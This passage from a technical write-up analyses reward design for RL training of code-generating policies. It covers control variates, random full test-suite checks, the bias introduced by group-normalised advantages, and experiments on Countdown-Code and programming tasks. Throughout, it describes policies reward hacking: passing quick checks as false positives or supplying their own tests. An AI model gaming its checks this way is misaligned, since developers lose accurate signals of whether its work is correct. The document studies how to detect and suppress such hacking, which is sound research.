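Restarting the paired cheap rollouts from states in the accurate simulator keeps them correlated with the accurate rollouts, but it also changes which situations they cover. The other cheap rollouts, which supply the average, continue from their own states. If the two sets of cheap rollouts have different averages, the bracketed term in the formula no longer averages zero. With $c = -0.8$, a difference of 0.1 shifts the average result by 0.08.

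The trainer could remove this bias by restarting all the cheap rollouts from the same accurate states. But then the correction would no longer cancel the noise that comes from which states the few accurate rollouts visited, even if the cheap simulator were perfect. Liu and colleagues chose to keep the bias. Neither of their safeguards would detect it, because both measure only noise and correlation. The good final scores, which come from the accurate simulator or the real robot, suggest that the bias did little harm in these tasks.

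### Random full checks for a test suite

A quick check and a full test suite are also a cheap and an accurate measure of the same thing. Let $B$ be the verdict of the quick check and $F$ that of the full suite, each 1 or 0. If a program passes the quick check, the verifier runs the rest of the suite with probability $q$ and gives the reward

$$r = B + \frac{m}{q}\,(F - B)$$

where $m$ is 1 if the rest of the suite ran and 0 if not. Because $m/q$ averages 1, the reward averages $F$. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, study this correction for GRPO as one of several ways to spend a limited number of full checks.

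A program that fails the quick check gets a reward of 0 and a correct program gets 1, whether or not the full suite runs. Only false positives have a random reward. At $q = 0.1$, a false positive gets 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. The mean is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-9) = 0$, the same reward the full suite would give, and the standard deviation is 3. The table assumes a quick check of 20 tests from a suite of 200.

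| Probability of a full check | Reward when it exposes a false positive | Standard deviation of a false positive's reward | Average tests run on a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 1.0 | 110 |
| 25% | −3 | 1.7 | 65 |
| 10% | −9 | 3.0 | 38 |
| 1% | −99 | 9.9 | 22 |

The last column matters most. Random full checks save time on correct programs, which stopping at the first failed test can't do. Unlike DeepCoder's fixed subset of tests, they also give false positives an average reward of zero, but they add more noise.

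*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for the final reward of an episode. A verified return stays unbiased if a prediction of the outcome is used only as a control variate, but using the prediction itself as the reward introduces a bias that the policy can exploit.

The trainer can reduce the noise by giving only part of the credit for passing the quick check:

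$$r = kB + \frac{m}{q}\,(F - kB)$$

The average is still $F$ for any fixed $k$. If a share $s$ of all programs is correct and a share $f$ is false positives, the average variance is proportional to $s(1-k)^2 + fk^2$. This is lowest at $k = s/(s+f)$, the share of programs passing the quick check that are correct. Compared with $k = 1$, this choice cuts the variance by 20% when 80% of passes are correct, and by 90% when the policy is exploiting the quick check so heavily that only 10% are correct.

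The probability of a full check can also vary between programs, as long as it is never zero and the formula uses each program's own probability. CUDA-L1 repeats only unusually high measurements, so ordinary ones have zero probability of being repeated, and no weighting could correct the errors among them.

A verifier that is right on average can still miss a new exploit at first. At $q = 0.1$, the exploit has a 35% chance of earning full reward ten times in a row, and each success makes it more common. But as it spreads, it also triggers more full checks, so it is unlikely to escape them for long.

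### Why group normalisation breaks the guarantee

Suppose seven programs in a group of eight fail the quick check and the eighth is a false positive. The full suite would give all eight a reward of 0, so every advantage would be zero. With random full checks at $q = 0.1$, the false positive earns 1 nine times in ten, and its group-normalised advantage is then +2.65. When the full check exposes it, it earns −9, but its advantage is only −2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The average advantage is

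$$0.9 \times 2.65 + 0.1 \times (-2.65) = +2.12$$

so training strongly encourages the false positive. If the trainer only subtracts the group mean, as Dr. GRPO does, the two advantages are +0.875 and −7.875, and the average is zero.

Subtracting the mean is safe because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Dividing by the standard deviation is a problem because the standard deviation depends on the same random draw as the reward.

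A large penalty also distorts the other advantages in its group. Suppose a group has three correct programs, four that fail the quick check and one false positive. If the verifier catches the false positive and gives it −9, the mean reward falls to −0.75. The four ordinary failures get a normalised advantage of +0.24, whereas with full-suite rewards it would have been −0.77. Without division by the group's standard deviation, these distortions still occur in single steps but cancel out over many steps.

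Li and colleagues saw the effect when they trained on Countdown-Code's arithmetic puzzles, starting from a policy that hacked in about a quarter of its rollouts. After 40 steps of random full checks without the division, fewer than 1% of rollouts were hacks, while with the division, hacks settled at 19%. In both runs, the target reward was lower for a hack than for an ordinary failure.

A trainer that wants to keep the division can correct the advantages instead of the rewards. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman described this in a blog post in October 2026. The trainer first computes the normalised advantages $A^{B}$ from the quick check. With probability $q$, it runs the full suite on every quick pass in the group and computes the advantages $A^{F}$ that result. The corrected advantage of each rollout is

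$$\hat A_i = A^{B}_i + \frac{m}{q}\,(A^{F}_i - A^{B}_i)$$

where $m$ is now the same for the whole group. The random factor enters only after the division, so the average is right. In the example with one false positive, the advantage is +2.65 nine times in ten and about −23.8 otherwise. Corrections that large cause their own problems, since many trainers limit the size of each update, and a limit that cuts off only the rare large corrections brings some of the bias back.

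### When noise matters more than bias

In Countdown-Code, correcting either the rewards or the advantages reduced hacking to about 2% or less. But the resulting policies were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than a policy trained with a biased method and a similar number of full checks.

That method, which Li and colleagues call low-pass budgeted audits, runs the full check on whole groups, starting with those where the fewest programs passed the quick check. An undetected false positive does the most damage in these groups, because each pass has a larger advantage when there are fewer of them. If an ordinary failure earns 0 and a pass earns 1, a false positive that the full check catches earns −1.

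Running the full check on every pass, with the same penalty, gave results within about two points of those from this method, which used 28% as many full checks. The unbiased corrections therefore lost accuracy because they were noisy, not because of the reward they were estimating. In a single run, raising the checking rate for groups with few passes and weighting the corrections accordingly recovered most of the loss.

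The choice of groups was essential. On programming problems where the policy could supply its own tests, the biased method almost eliminated hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget but groups in random order, 36% to 52% of rollouts were hacks at the end, compared with 53% without any full checks. The average reward helps explain why random order worked poorly. If the verifier checks a third of the false positives and gives those −1, a false positive still earns an average of $\frac{2}{3} \times 1 + \frac{1}{3} \times (-1)$, or about +0.33, which is more than an honest failure earns.

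When the budget allowed full checks on only 10% of quick passes, the biased method also failed, with hack rates of 40% and 45% in two runs. Correcting the advantages with the weight $1/q$ still worked, with a hack rate of 0.8%, but this was tested in only one run. Unbiased weighting may therefore be worth the added noise when full checks are very scarce.

Even the exact reward from the full check can be slow to remove hacking that the policy has already learned. When Li and colleagues checked every pass on the programming problems and gave hacks the same reward as ordinary failures, 1% to 21% of rollouts were still hacks at the end of the three runs. If a group contains only hacks and failures, every advantage is zero under that reward, so the update doesn't discourage the hacks. Some correct programs also supplied their own tests, and rewarding those programs reinforced the habit. With the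 −1 penalty, hacking disappeared in all three runs. A designer who starts random full checks before hacking becomes common may not need the penalty, but these experiments all began after hacking was already common.

Moya and colleagues use random full checks in another way. They keep the reward from the quick check and add a separate push away from the errors that the full checks find. They adjust this push so that it doesn't slow the rise in the acceptance rate. They tested the method on a digit-replacement task with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Fully checking a quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% from checking them all.

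The method did much worse in Countdown-Code, where hacks rose to 65% of rollouts. Li and colleagues had to adapt the method because the original version made the policy collapse within one step, so this may not be a fair test.

All of these experiments used small models. Li and colleagues used a full check that was reliable and took little computation, and they have not tried their methods with one that is slow or sometimes wrong. Under these corrections, a full check that sometimes rejected correct programs would be especially harmful. At $q = 0.1$, a correct program that it rejected would earn −9 instead of 0.
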